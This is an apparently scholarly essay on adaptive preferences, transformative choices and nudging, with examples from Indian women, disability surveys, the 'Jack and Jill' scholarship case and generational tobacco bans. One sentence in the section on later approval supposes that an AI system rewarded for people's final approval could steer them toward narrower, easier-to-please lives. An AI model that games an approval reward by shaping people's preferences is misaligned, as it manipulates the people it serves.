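Nussbaum takes most of her examples from her time with women in India. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the abuse was bad but part of a woman's lot, and she did not see herself as having rights that he was violating. In a desert area near Mahbubnagar, in what was then Andhra Pradesh, women were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme arrived, they did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. Afterwards they were much more discontented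 and petitioned the local authorities for water, electricity and a health visitor.

Nussbaum also takes a case from *A Quiet Revolution*, Martha Chen's book about rural Bangladesh. A development agency offered literacy materials to village women, who showed little interest. The agency then started again by helping them form cooperatives where they could talk about their own problems, and many came to want to read. If it had applied Elster's test after its first attempt, it would have concluded that the women didn't want to read. People may not want an option until it has been available for some time in a form they can use.

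A woman resigned in the way Vasanti was, who hates what happens to her but expects nothing else, still has a frustrated desire, though she doesn't demand a remedy. The Mahbubnagar women seem closer to never having formed the desire, at least for things like sanitation. In none of these cases did a single person set out to prevent a desire, as someone hiding burger adverts would, but husbands and officials often benefited when the women didn't ask for more.

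### How much silence proves

Preventing a desire from forming also prevents the frustration and complaints that would have alerted other people. This weakens the common inference that nothing is wrong if nobody complains.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a village wrongs its women by keeping them out of school. Assume that women who aren't wronged never complain, and that a woman who wants schooling and can't get it complains 80% of the time. If all excluded women still want schooling, a woman's silence lowers the probability of a wrong from 50% to about 17%, which is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1). But if exclusion prevents the desire in 90% of cases, a wronged woman stays silent with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.92, and a woman's silence lowers the probability of a wrong only to about 48%. Asking more women helps less than one might expect, because the same upbringing shaped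 them all.

In this calculation, however, silence never raises the probability of oppression above 50%. Silence is weak evidence that all is well, so treating contentment as a sign of oppression is the opposite mistake. The outsider needs some other source of information.

Health is a good subject for studying this because we can compare what people say with measurements. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although life expectancy and mortality figures typically show the poor to be worse off. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared survey answers with diagnostic tests on the same people and found that self-reports substantially understate both hypertension and lung disease. Not all of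 this underreporting is adaptation, because hypertension often has no symptoms, and a man who fails to report it may want to be healthy but not know that he is ill. But people who don't know they are ill and people who have adapted to illness may both fail to report it, so a survey of complaints would miss both.

There is also some evidence that wants expand as options do. The Guild for Service, an Indian organisation that has worked with widows for five decades, recalls that many of them once accepted humiliation and deprivation, and believed they were paying for past sins. It reports that their attitudes have changed, and credits government policies on social security, shelter homes and inheritance with much of the progress. This is roughly what we would expect from Elster's test if the earlier acceptance was adaptive, but the evidence is the organisation's own impression, and much else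 changed over those decades.

All this gives us a reason to worry about preventing desires, however bad or harmless we think a missing desire is in itself. If an official turns a girl away at the school gate, she can appeal and her parents can complain. If she never thinks of going to school, the situation may last for decades. On the proactive view, overriding a desire of strength 1 loses 2 points and preventing it loses 1. Suppose those are losses per year, and that complaints end the refusal after five years while the prevention lasts forty. The refusal then loses 10 points in total and the prevention 40. On antifrustrationism, the missing desire loses no points however long it is missing, though the girl may have other desires that go unmet because she can't read.

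### Which adapted preferences to distrust

Everyone adapts their wants to what is available to some extent. Most people who once wanted to be astronauts no longer do, and few people would see that as a problem. Philosophers have therefore looked for a test that separates suspect preferences from sensible ones. They mainly look at how a preference arose, what is preferred, or whether the person who holds the preference endorses it.

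Elster's test is about how a preference was formed. Ben Colburn agrees with him that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks he doesn't adequately explain why. Colburn's explanation is that adaptation works only if its cause stays hidden from the person. The fox lost his desire for the grapes because he can't reach them, and he could hardly go on thinking them sour if he recognised that this was the reason. Someone whose preference depends on a cause that must stay hidden from them hasn't decided on it for themselves. Character planning passes Colburn's test because the planner knows what is changing their preferences. The test resembles the one for nudges that we applied to Alice's food filter, which was also about whether an influence would survive discovery.

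*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* locates the fault in the person's reasoning. It responds to Dale Dorsey, who has called adaptive preferences a red herring, by arguing that people with some of these preferences make a peculiar error when they change the meaning of the reasons behind them. The fox could illustrate this. He may still say that he dislikes unripe grapes, but he now uses "unripe" for the kind of red-skinned grape he used to call ripe.

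Historical tests can miss serious deprivation, though. A woman may eat last and least because her husband will hit her if she doesn't. She knows why she has this preference, and her reasoning is sound. Nussbaum would distrust the preference because of its content. She lists central capabilities that any decent society should secure for everyone, including bodily health, bodily integrity and the use of one's mind, and she holds that people's willingness to go without them doesn't weaken their claim to them. She doesn't require anyone to use these capabilities, so a monk who has access to food may still choose to fast.

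An obvious objection to a list is that the woman in the village usually isn't the one who writes it. Serene Khader tries to rely less on such a list. She considers a preference adaptive in the worrying sense if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, it formed under conditions unfavourable to flourishing, and we would expect the person to change it under better conditions. She wants a minimal conception of flourishing that comes from deliberation across cultures. She also rejects the idea that people with such preferences lack autonomy in general. For example, a woman may accept less food than her husband while insisting on respect from her neighbours.

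Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences more broadly, arguing that many of those other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. It makes sense to want things you have some chance of getting, and he distinguishes good adaptive preferences from bad ones by the holder's own appraisal. If you reflect on a preference and stand by it, its origin in limited options needn't matter. It is hard to say how much reflection is enough. Bruckner acknowledges that people can endorse irrational preferences on reflection, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and that requiring full information about the alternatives would be too demanding. This is a serious gap for people whose options were always narrow, since the information they lack may be what would have changed their minds.

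| Case | Did a hidden process cause it? | Does it fall below basic flourishing? | Would the person endorse it on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Fontaine's starving fox | Yes | Yes | Probably not, once he saw why he gave up |
| A wife who eats last to avoid a beating | No | Yes | Perhaps, as the best of bad options |
| A monk who trained himself to want little | No | No, because he could eat | Yes |
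| A failed footballer who drifted into coaching and loves it | Perhaps | No | Yes |

The second row is the most awkward for Bruckner and Colburn. But if the woman endorses eating last only as the best of bad options, she is endorsing a choice within her situation, and may well detest the situation itself. Khader emphasizes this difference because outsiders often assume that people who accept such a bargain believe in it.

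### Disabled people who report that they are fine

The argument about adaptive preferences is most contested when applied to disability. Many people assume that disability makes a life worse. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes (2009) points to the growing number of disabled people who say they are fine, but a sceptic can reply that they have merely adapted, like the fox.

Barnes thinks this reply would also discredit testimony that we accept. Someone who is gay in a hostile society may say that they value being gay and wouldn't change it. The hostility has limited their options, but we don't conclude that they have talked themselves into valuing it. The sceptic treats disability differently only because they already believe that it is bad for people, which is the question the testimony was supposed to help settle. Barnes holds that disability is a mere difference. It may involve particular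 losses, but it doesn't by itself make a person worse off, and much of the harm comes from how society treats disabled people.

There are surveys on this, and they don't all point the same way. For *The disability paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger carried out semi-structured interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with serious and persistent disabilities, 54.3% said that their quality of life was good or excellent. That is far more than most outsiders would guess, but it leaves 45.7% who did not say so. A 1994 study by Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues measured how wrong outsiders can be. Only 18% of emergency care staff imagined that they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, whereas 92% of a comparison group who had such injuries said that they were. (A survey of this kind can't include people who died, some of them perhaps by choice.)

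Both studies asked people at only one point in time, so neither can show whether disability changed how they felt. Richard Lucas (2007) used two national panel surveys that interviewed the same people every year, and followed 679 Germans and 272 Britons who became disabled. Their reported well-being fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little in the following years. This counts against the claim that becoming disabled makes no difference. It also weakens the sceptic's case, because people whose ratings fall and stay low don't seem to be adapting without noticing. The figures don't separate the effect of impairment from the effects of losing a job or having to live in an inaccessible flat, so they don't refute Barnes. They also cover only people who became disabled, so they are little guide to the experience of people who were born disabled and have nothing to compare it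 with.

In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo (2021) argues that neither of the common accounts of adaptive preferences, based on autonomy or on well-being, supports blanket claims that disabled people's judgments about their own lives are distorted. This seems right, because each account requires looking at how a particular person came to have a preference or what it does to them. In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, Jessica Begon warns that pervasive mistrust of people who already struggle to be heard is itself an injustice, but that if we take every adapted preference at face value, we may fail to recognise oppression.

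A person born deaf may never want to hear music, and a girl in a remote village may never want to read. Neither complains. If only the second case involves a wrong, something other than the missing desire must explain the difference, such as whether anyone denied them something they were owed.

### Acting against a want that formed unjustly

Suppose we are confident that a woman's preference is adaptive, and that it was wrong to put her in the conditions that produced it. It doesn't follow that anyone may override it now. She would have to live with the frustration, and others have already settled one important matter without her. Ignoring what she says as an adult seems to wrong her again, after she was denied options when she was young.

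Begon offers a way to act on such suspicions without insulting anyone. A preference can be a poor guide to a person's best interests or to what society owes them, and the second doesn't imply that the person is irrational. For example, a wheelchair user may have stopped caring about the town library because it has always had steps. His indifference may be reasonable, and he may be right that he has better things to do, but the town still owes him a ramp. Building it doesn't override his preference, since he remains free never to go. Many remedies for adaptive preferences similarly leave the person's own desires alone, and the desires they do override often belong to someone else, such as a husband who would rather his wife didn't have her own income.

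Cases are harder when helping means acting against what the person wants. The philosopher Uma Narayan warns that outsiders tend to picture women in restrictive communities either as dupes who accept every local norm or as prisoners who reject them all. She discusses women of the Pirzada community in Old Delhi, who live in seclusion and veil in public. They complained of drawbacks such as discomfort and lost education, but also valued the standing that veiling gave them. Narayan describes such choices as bargains over a bundle of good and bad things that the women can't separate. Forbidding the veil would remove its benefits and might leave the women confined to their homes.

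Rosa Terlazzo argues that a single adaptive preference can be bad for its holder from one point in time and good from another. A girl whose parents remove her from school at ten may grow up to love her household and her weaving. For the ten-year-old, this future may well be worse than one in which she goes to university. But by forty she has formed her attachments, and what she now cares about may be better for her than an academic life would be. Terlazzo holds that this can be true on all the main theories of well-being, including those that say some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

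If Terlazzo is right, it can be wrong to prevent a desire and also wrong, thirty years later, to override the one that formed in its place. An unwelcome consequence is that those who deprive people of options can weaken the case for intervening by waiting. But the delayweakens only the case for changing *her* life against her will, not her claim to compensation, and it doesn't justify taking her daughter out of school.

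Khader proposes widening people's options with their participation. Someone who suspects that a preference is adaptive should talk to the person and work out with her what is keeping her from flourishing and what would help. The reasons for this are practical as well as moral. If an aid agency assumes that a woman eats last because she thinks she deserves less, it may offer her classes in self-esteem. But if she eats last to avoid a beating, she needs somewhere safe to go, and probably money. Vasanti eventually left her husband, and a loan from a women's organisation later freed her from depending on her brothers as well.

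Participation also makes it easier to tell adaptation from a considered choice, because it brings out any complaints that adaptation had suppressed. It does not guarantee that people will be happier. The women near Mahbubnagar became more dissatisfied once they knew what they lacked, and if the authorities had refused them clean water, the programme would have left them with new desires and no way to satisfy them.

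Some people also can't wait for a long conversation. Nussbaum generally wants governments to offer capabilities and leave adults free to decline them, but she makes an exception for children and supports compulsory schooling. This may override a ten-year-old's wish to stay at home, but if she stays at home, there may be many things she never comes to want.

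## Stopping someone from making a life-changing choice

Compulsory schooling overrides a child's wish to stay at home partly for the sake of desires she doesn't have yet. Adults also face choices that will change what they want, and their friends and relatives sometimes try to make those choices for them. Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, imagines two childhood sweethearts, Jack and Jill. Jill wants to go to university elsewhere and wins a full scholarship. Jack, who hopes to spend his life in their village, considers stopping her from taking it.

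If Jack succeeds, he overrides Jill's present desire to go to university. He also prevents the desires she would have formed there, which might have included a passion for geology or a wish to live abroad. This second effect is easy to overlook because nobody knows what those desires would have been. Both effects occur in the original story, but small changes to what Jack does can produce one without the other.

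| What Jack does | Does he override her desire to go? | Does he prevent the desires university would have given her? |
|---|---|---|
| Burns her scholarship letter, and she never gets another chance | Yes | Yes |
| Makes her miss the deadline, so that she goes a year later | Yes, for a year | Mostly not |
| Throws away the scholarship advert before she has ever thought of leaving | No | Yes |
| Persuades her to stay | No, he removes it | Yes |

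Jack isn't being paternalistic on Gerald Dworkin's definition, because he wants Jill's company and so doesn't act solely for her good. But people in his position often come to believe that what they want is also best for the other person. Jack may sincerely think that Jill would be miserable away from home. Whether this belief could justify what he does depends partly on whether anyone can know how she would feel there.

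### Why neither of them can work out what university is worth

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that the usual method of making decisions does not work for choices like Jill's. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it, such as how an unfamiliar fruit tastes. It is personally transformative if it changes their core preferences. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both, and her main example is becoming a parent.

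Villiger's (2024) overview *Transformative Experience*, which has the same title as Paul's book, sets out the argument step by step. The usual method is to list the possible outcomes of each option, multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add up the results and pick the option with the highest total. Suppose Jill thinks she has a 70% chance of loving university, which would be worth 10, and a 30% chance of hating it, which would be worth −10. Going is then worth 7 − 3 = 4, so she should go if staying is worth less than 4.

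Paul objects to assigning the 10 and the −10. Much of an outcome's value depends on what it is like to live through it, and Paul thinks we assess this by imagining ourselves there. Jill has never had an experience like it, so she can't imagine it well enough to give it a number. She also doesn't know what she would care about afterwards. Even if she did, she would still have to decide whether to choose by her present preferences or by the ones she would acquire.

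Jack is in no better position to know. Even if he had been to university, he would know only what it was like for him. Akhlaghi makes this point about two brothers, Charlie and Adam. Charlie may have felt joy and unconditional love when he held his baby, but Adam, whose history is different, might feel fear and resentment when he holds his.

Many philosophers think that Paul exaggerates the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several of their replies. Someone who has looked after a much younger sibling already knows a fair amount about being a parent, and Jill may have spent a summer away from home. In another reply, a mystery box delights everyone who looks inside, although none of them can describe what they saw, so it would be reasonable to look. Similarly, if nearly all graduates are glad they went to university, Jill could rely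 on that without knowing what university is like.

The philosopher Sarah Moss points out that such figures are a guide for Jill only if she can rule out belonging to a group they don't fit. If students from remote villages usually drop out, the national average won't help her much. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which Villiger cites, also offers some evidence against Paul. It found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones, though they might be bad at both.

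Paul's own solution is that Jill can choose by asking whether she wants to discover what university would be like, however it turns out. Few have accepted this, partly because it doesn't help people choose between two transformative options. Jill may face such a choice, since marrying Jack at nineteen could change her as much as a degree would.

### Weighting past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses changing preferences in his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group. Each self assigns utilities to the possible lives and is given a weight, and the person should choose the option with the highest weighted total. If she doesn't know what her future self will prefer, she can use evidence about how other people changed after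 similar choices.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Jill scores the two lives from 0 to 10. As a child she wanted to live next door to Jack for ever, so past Jill gives the village an 8 and university a 2. Present Jill gives university a 7 and the village a 4. If she chooses university, there is an 80% chance that graduate Jill would give her life a 7 and a 20% chance that she would give it a 2, which averages 6. If she chooses the village, villager Jill would be very contented and give her life a 9.

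| | University | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Past Jill | 2 | 8 |
| Present Jill | 7 | 4 |
| Future Jill, scoring the life she has | 6 | 9 |
| Total if the weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Total if the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

Jill should go if her present self has a weight of 0.6, and stay if that weight drops to 0.3. (With past Jill's weight fixed at 0.1, the verdict changes when present Jill's falls below 0.55.)

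Jack's interference also has two separate effects in the example. It overrides Jill's desire to go, which leaves her present self 3 points less satisfied, and it prevents the graduate's desires from forming, which leaves a future self who is 3 points better satisfied. With the first set of weights, overriding loses 1.8 points, the change in her future desires gains 0.9, and her childhood wish adds 0.6, so interference makes things worse by 0.3. With the other set, overriding loses only 0.9, the change in her future desires gains 1.8, and her childhood wish still adds 0.6, so interference makes things better by 1.5. Later contentment can more easily make up for overriding a present desire when the future gets more weight.

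This is worrying if Jack chooses the weights. Jill can set them to express how much she cares about her past and future, but he could set them to keep her at home. Pettigrew (2023) discusses a similar problem about pensions in *Nudging for changing selves*. Suppose a planner nudges you to raise your monthly contribution from £140 to £200. Whether this serves your ends depends on how much it is rational to discount the future, and it is unclear whether the planner should use their own view about that or yours.

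Paul objected in 2022 that Pettigrew's proposal treats a person's future selves as if they were other people, and that it assumes we can compare the scores that different selves give. Graduate Jill's 6 may reflect higher standards rather than a worse life. Villager Jill's 9 may be adaptive in Elster's sense. If so, Pettigrew's method counts it in Jack's favour that he narrowed her options and she got used to it.

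### A right to find out who one will become

Akhlaghi asks when it is permissible to try to stop another person from making a transformative choice, and he counts force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion as interference. In his example, Jill is deciding whether to go to university, and the question is whether Jack may try to stop her. Akhlaghi rejects three answers. The first is that Jack may interfere if university would leave Jill knowing less or change her for the worse. The second is that he may interfere if doing so is in her best interests, and the third is that he may if going would not maximise her expected utility.

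All three answers depend on facts about Jill's future that nobody can know when she chooses. The answers about interests and utility also require Jack to decide whether to count present Jill's or future Jill's, and either decision seems arbitrary. Akhlaghi adds that a person may act only with good reason to believe that the conditions for permissibly doing so are met. If any of the three answers were right, nobody could have such reason, so nobody could ever permissibly interfere with a transformative choice. But surely we may stop someone who wants to discover what it is like to go on a killing spree, or to cut off their own body from the waist down. He therefore concludes that all three answers are false.

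In their place he proposes a right to revelatory autonomy, which is the right to decide for oneself whether to discover, by making a transformative choice, how one's life will go and who one will become. This right rests on the value of self-authorship. Jill can't control who university will turn her into, because she can't foresee it, but she can control whether she finds out. Having that control will later help her to see herself as someone she helped to make.

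The right gives other people a matching duty not to interfere. The right belongs to the person who faces the choice now, so others can respect it without knowing anything about future Jill's interests. It is stronger for choices that are more likely to change a person's core preferences, so interfering with someone's decision to go to university takes a much better reason than interfering with their decision to eat a first cheeseburger. Other moral considerations can outweigh the right, as the victims' lives do in the killing spree case, but Jack's loneliness seems far too weak a reason.

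The duty can also rule out reasoning with Jill. Akhlaghi argues that this respects her ability to reason but may still fail to respect her self-authorship. Jack might press his arguments too early or too forcefully for her to think the matter through, or speak as if he knew what university would be like for her. But according to Christ's College, Cambridge, where Akhlaghi works, he grants that some advice is permissible if the person asks for it, such as factual information. Jack can also presumably tell Jill that he would miss her, since he would be describing his own feelings rather than predicting anything about her.

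However, the right covers only transformative choices that a person faces, so it doesn't apply to every case in the first table. If Jack burns the letter, he interferes with a choice Jill is making, and the desires he prevents are ones she had decided to risk acquiring. If he throws away the advert before she has seen it, she never faces the choice, so it is hard to see how he violates her right. This result is awkward because it gives anyone who wants to control another person's life a reason to act early.

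### Two challenges to the right

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, criticise every part of this account. They argue first that it fares no better epistemically than the answers it is supposed to replace. The person who wants to cut their body in half seems to be an example. Akhlaghi thinks a friend's reasons to protect this person from gratuitous harm outweigh the person's right. But calling it harm means judging in advance how the experience would turn out, which was supposed to be impossible. The judgment is surely correct in this extreme case, but outsiders are often wrong about less extreme ones, as the emergency staff were about life after a spinal injury. If we may rely on such judgments when they are obvious enough, the rejected answers could rely on them too.

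They also argue that the right applies to the wrong choices. It can't hold for a wide range of transformative choices, such as the killing spree, and it would hold for many that are unlikely to transform anybody. It is odd to say that the killer has a right to discover who he would become by killing, and that his victims' lives merely outweigh that right. The second problem arises when a woman goes to a monastery for a month hoping to find a new self and comes home much as she left. A friend who had locked her in to stop her from going would still have wronged her.

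Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald still accept what they regard as the core insight, that interfering in such choices, even by argument, is justified much less often than we assume. That may be all Jill needs, because Jack already has no right to burn the letter, given her ordinary claim to run her own life. If he can't know how university would turn out for her, he also can't excuse burning it as being for her own good.

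Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, accepts the right to revelatory autonomy and adds a counterpart, the right to affirm who one has been by declining to be transformed. In one example, Samuel, a seventeen-year-old, has earned enough credits to enter university a year early. Silver thinks his parents may make him attend school, but would wrong him by forcing him to skip his last year and start university, even if this would make him happier. It also seems wrong for someone who takes a job in a very different culture to expect their spouse to come along.

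Silver argues that the wrong of disrupting people's plans doesn't fully explain these examples, because it would seem wrong to impose such a change even on a young adult who had no plans. On Silver's account, a history of self-authorship is part of what makes someone's values their own rather than urges that happen to move them. Silver accepts that people who have only just become autonomous therefore have less to affirm and so a weaker claim. This weakens the right for people of about Samuel's age, who face many of these choices.

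The right has other limits. Bullies and criminals may forfeit it because their present way of living violates other people's rights. In *The Terminator*, Sarah Connor learns that her future son will be crucial to humanity's survival. Silver thinks she may well be obliged to have him, but is less sure that anyone may demand that she do so.

When Samuel stays at school, he prevents himself from forming the desires he would have formed by starting university early. If not forming a desire were bad enough by itself to justify interference, his parents might be right to insist that he go. The two rights treat forming new desires and not forming them alike, and leave the decision to the person whose desires they are. They also apply to both members of a couple. Jill may not insist that Jack come with her, and Jack's right to stay as he is does not entitle him to her company.

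### People who would approve either way

Jack might defend himself by saying that Jill will be happy in the village and will one day agree that staying was right. Governments sometimes use a similar standard. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudges, say that a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves. *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'* (Sunstein, 2017) begins with easy cases. In one, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets, so his doctor reminds him by text message. He approves of the result before and after.

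Mary's case is harder. She is given a health plan by default and has no firm preference beforehand. If the default is a cheap plan with limited cover, she likes it and stays. If it is instead an expensive plan with better cover, she likes that too. The standard rules out any plan she would dislike, but it doesn't determine which of these two should be the default.

Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that life-changing choices can have the same structure. The standard then gives no single answer, because people might be happy with whichever choice they made. At forty, Jill could be glad she went or glad she stayed.

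Later approval can also mislead if the person had a clear preference beforehand. Pettigrew describes someone who prefers to remain childless but knows that if he adopted a child, he would bond with it and prefer his new life. The government nudges him into adopting, and afterwards he is glad. The nudge is acceptable if we judge it only by his later approval, but the government pushed him towards something he didn't want and relied on his values changing to justify it.

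Pettigrew compares this to justifying an act on the grounds that one will be glad to have done it, a form of reasoning that the philosopher Elizabeth Harman has criticised. In one example, Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, there will be no such risk. If she went ahead now, she would love that child and not want to have had a different one, but that is no reason not to wait. Similarly, Jill might stay in the village, have children with Jack and be unable to wish for a life without them. Her attachment would be genuine, but it wouldn't show that Jack was right to burn the letter.

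Pettigrew suggests improving the standard by asking people whether they are glad that someone nudged them, as well as whether they are glad about what they chose. Jill may be happy that she stayed and still be furious when she learns about the letter. The added question works unless the change in her values has also changed her view of being nudged.

Another test requires the person's approval both before and after the influence. Burning the letter fails because Jill objects beforehand. But the test also rules out some influences that seem harmless. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who likes talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off. Later, he can't imagine why anyone would do it. If he didn't want to be put off, the warnings fail the test. When Jack throws away the advert, Jill has no view about the scholarship yet, so he would have to guess what she would have said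 if she had known about it.

In a chapter of *Decisions about Decisions*, Sunstein suggests that when preferences depend on the choice, we should stop asking about them and ask which life would be better. He counts pleasure, purpose and psychological richness as relevant. Paul and Sunstein think such a standard might settle cases where people would be happy either way, despite serious doubts about whether we can compare goods this different. The standard could help Jill think about her own choice. Jack, though, would have to judge how much purpose and richness there would be in a life neither of them has seen, and he has an interest in the answer.

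Predicted approval is a poor guide for anyone who wants to steer another person's life. A person's later approval is evidence that a choice was good for them only to the extent that they would have been less likely to approve if it had been bad. Suppose there is a 50% chance that staying would be good for Jill. If she is 90% likely to approve later whether or not staying was good for her, her approval leaves that chance at 50%. If she is only 60% likely to approve when staying is bad for her, her approval raises the chance that staying was good to just 60%, which is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6).

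People who steer others towards whatever they will later approve of also have a reason to favour lives that make others easy to please. If 85% of graduates and 95% of villagers say they are glad of how they live, someone steering by approval would keep everyone in the village, even if the villagers are more satisfied only because they have less to compare their lives with. An AI system rewarded for people's final approval could have the same incentive. Sunstein acknowledges this danger by recalling the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. He still thinks later approval matters, because a nudge that leaves people unhappy with the result has at least failed by their own standards.

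### The graduate who never exists

If Jack burns the letter, he wrongs the Jill who wanted to go. It is less clear whether he also wrongs anyone by preventing the desires Jill would have formed. Graduate Jill would have loved geology, but she never exists, so she can't have a complaint.

Some descriptions of transformative experience suggest that it replaces one person with another. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who is going to inherit a fortune and fears that it will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. If university would replace Jill with a different person in this way, the graduate would be a merely possible person, and we don't usually think we wrong people by never bringing them into existence. Jack could even claim that he had saved Jill's life, although she had chosen to risk it.

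This seems too strong for most life-changing choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account by the philosopher Chan on which someone can remain metaphysically the same person while acquiring a new practical identity, which includes things like core preferences and life goals. On that account, the person who would have loved geology is Jill, who still lives in the village. If anyone has a complaint about the missing desires, it is Jill, though whether they are a loss to her depends on whether the proactive or the reactive view of welfare is right.

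The thrown-away advert is the hardest case, because Jack hasn't overridden a desire to go, interfered with a choice Jill was facing or left her unhappy. If he has wronged her, it must be because of a desire or an entitlement she already had. She may have wanted to stay open to other ways of living, as Lena did before her friends hid the choir from her. Or she may have been entitled to hear about the scholarship, for example because the school had sent her the advert and Jack took it from her letterbox. If neither is true, and Jack just saw a poster in town and never mentioned it, it is hard to say that he has wronged anybody, even if Jill would have had a much better life with the scholarship.

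## A generational ban on tobacco sales

A generational ban makes it illegal ever to sell tobacco to people born on or after a certain date, while people born earlier can go on buying it for life. Three countries have passed such laws. The ban resembles Jack's hiding of the scholarship, but it keeps an option from a whole generation rather than from one person. Its supporters hope that the younger group will never want to smoke. If they never do, the ban prevents a desire in that group and leaves alone the people who already have it, whereas a ban on all sales would override a desire that millions of people hold today.

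### The three laws

| | United Kingdom | Maldives | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers people born on or after | 1 January 2009 | 1 January 2007 | 1 January 2009 |
| Start date | 1 January 2027 | 1 November 2025 | Never began; Parliament repealed it in February 2024 |
| What it forbids | Selling to them, or buying on their behalf | Selling to them, and their buying or using tobacco | Selling to them, or supplying them in a public place |

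The UK's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Its generational ban covers herbal smoking products and cigarette papers as well as tobacco, with the same birth date in all four nations. The new offences apply to shops and to adults who buy for someone else, so a person born in 2009 will not break the law by smoking. The oldest people the ban covers turn 18 on the day it takes effect, so nobody loses a legal right to buy that they had the day before.

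The Maldives Ministry of Health (2025) describes its ban as the first nationwide one in the world. Nobody lost an existing right, because the country had already raised the purchase age from 18 to 21 in 2024, as plus.mv's *Maldives Generational Ban on Tobacco Products Goes Live* (2025) reports. Tobacco Reporter's *Maldives Sets Generational Tobacco Ban* reports that most participants in a poll held by the president wanted to cover everyone born from 2000 onwards, but the cabinet chose 2007. The earlier date would have included 25-year-olds who had been buying cigarettes legally for years. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt distinguishes withdrawing a freedom, as the earlier date would have done, from withholding one.

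New Zealand passed its law in 2022, along with plans to cut the number of tobacco shops from about 6,000 to 600 and to remove almost 95% of the nicotine from cigarettes. A new coalition government then repealed all three measures. Casey Costello, the associate health minister, gave the reasons in a Cabinet paper, published by the Ministry of Health as *Options to repeal amendments to the Smokefree Environments and Regulated Products Act* (2024). The coalition agreements had promised the repeal. Costello also preferred helping people to quit over putting up barriers, and thought shopkeepers would struggle to enforce a purchase age that kept changing. The paper raises the risk of a black market, but only in connection with the other two measures. It estimates that the repeal might bring in an extra NZ$1.5 billion in tax over four years, which it lists as a financial implication and not as a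 reason.

None of these reasons is based on a right to smoke, and the worry about shopkeepers is open to question. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care points out in *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026) that a fixed date spares retailers from calculating anyone's age. Retailers will still eventually have to ask middle-aged customers for identification. RNZ's *Smokefree generation law scrapped by coalition government* (2024) reports that the repeal passed just before midnight under urgency. The public health group PHCC notes that this procedure leaves no room for public submissions. Because the ban never began, New Zealand provides no evidence on whether one works.

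### What a ban on all sales would add

The UK has about 5.3 million smokers. If Parliament banned all tobacco sales, most of them would still want cigarettes the next day but could no longer legally buy them. The ledger from Parfit's drug case gives a rough way to compare this with a generational ban. Suppose that, without the generational ban, some people would have become smokers, each with a desire of strength 1 that they would have satisfied. Let *q* be the share of these people in whom the ban prevents the desire, and suppose the rest come to want tobacco anyway and can't get it.

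On the proactive view, which counts a satisfied desire as a benefit, the generational ban's average loss per person is *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 2, or 2 − *q*. On antifrustrationism, which counts only frustration, it is 1 − *q*. Under a ban on all sales, each current smoker loses 2 on the proactive view and 1 on antifrustrationism. If *q* is 0.8, the generational ban's average loss is smaller: 1.2 on the proactive view and 0.2 on antifrustrationism. If *q* is 0, the two bans cause equal losses per person, because everyone in the younger group ends up wanting something they can't have.

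The calculation leaves out health, which is the main reason for either ban, and smokers' desires to be rid of the habit. *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026), the government's announcement, quotes the head of Cancer Research UK as saying that three-quarters of smokers wish they had never started. A total ban would frustrate those smokers' desire to smoke but might help satisfy their desire to be rid of the habit.

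People who already want tobacco also go to some trouble to get it. Bhutan relaxed its tobacco ban after smuggling undermined it, according to the news agency report *Maldives Tobacco Tax Cut Sparks Debate on Balancing Taxation and Enforcement* (2026). The Maldives has had a similar problem with high prices. It more than doubled its main cigarette duty in late 2024, and Hameed (2026), in *A WHO rate, unseen studies and a U-turn*, reports that legal imports fell by 77.5% the following year. But many smokers had switched to smuggled brands or rolling tobacco, and in November 2025 a former deputy speaker told parliament that smuggled cigarettes now outnumbered legal ones. In July 2026 the government halved the duty, expecting the price of a pack to fall from about 250 rufiyaa to 125.

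Critics of generational bans sometimes cite the Maldives as a warning, but most of this happened before its generational ban began. The case is better evidence of how existing smokers respond when a government obstructs them, so it counts more against a total ban. The tax cut does make it harder for the generational ban to work, because cheaper cigarettes for people born in 2006 are also cheaper for their younger friends.

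### Does the ban prevent the desire or only block it?

A shop can refuse to serve people without making them want cigarettes any less. The ban prevents a desire to smoke only if it affects people before they start wanting to.

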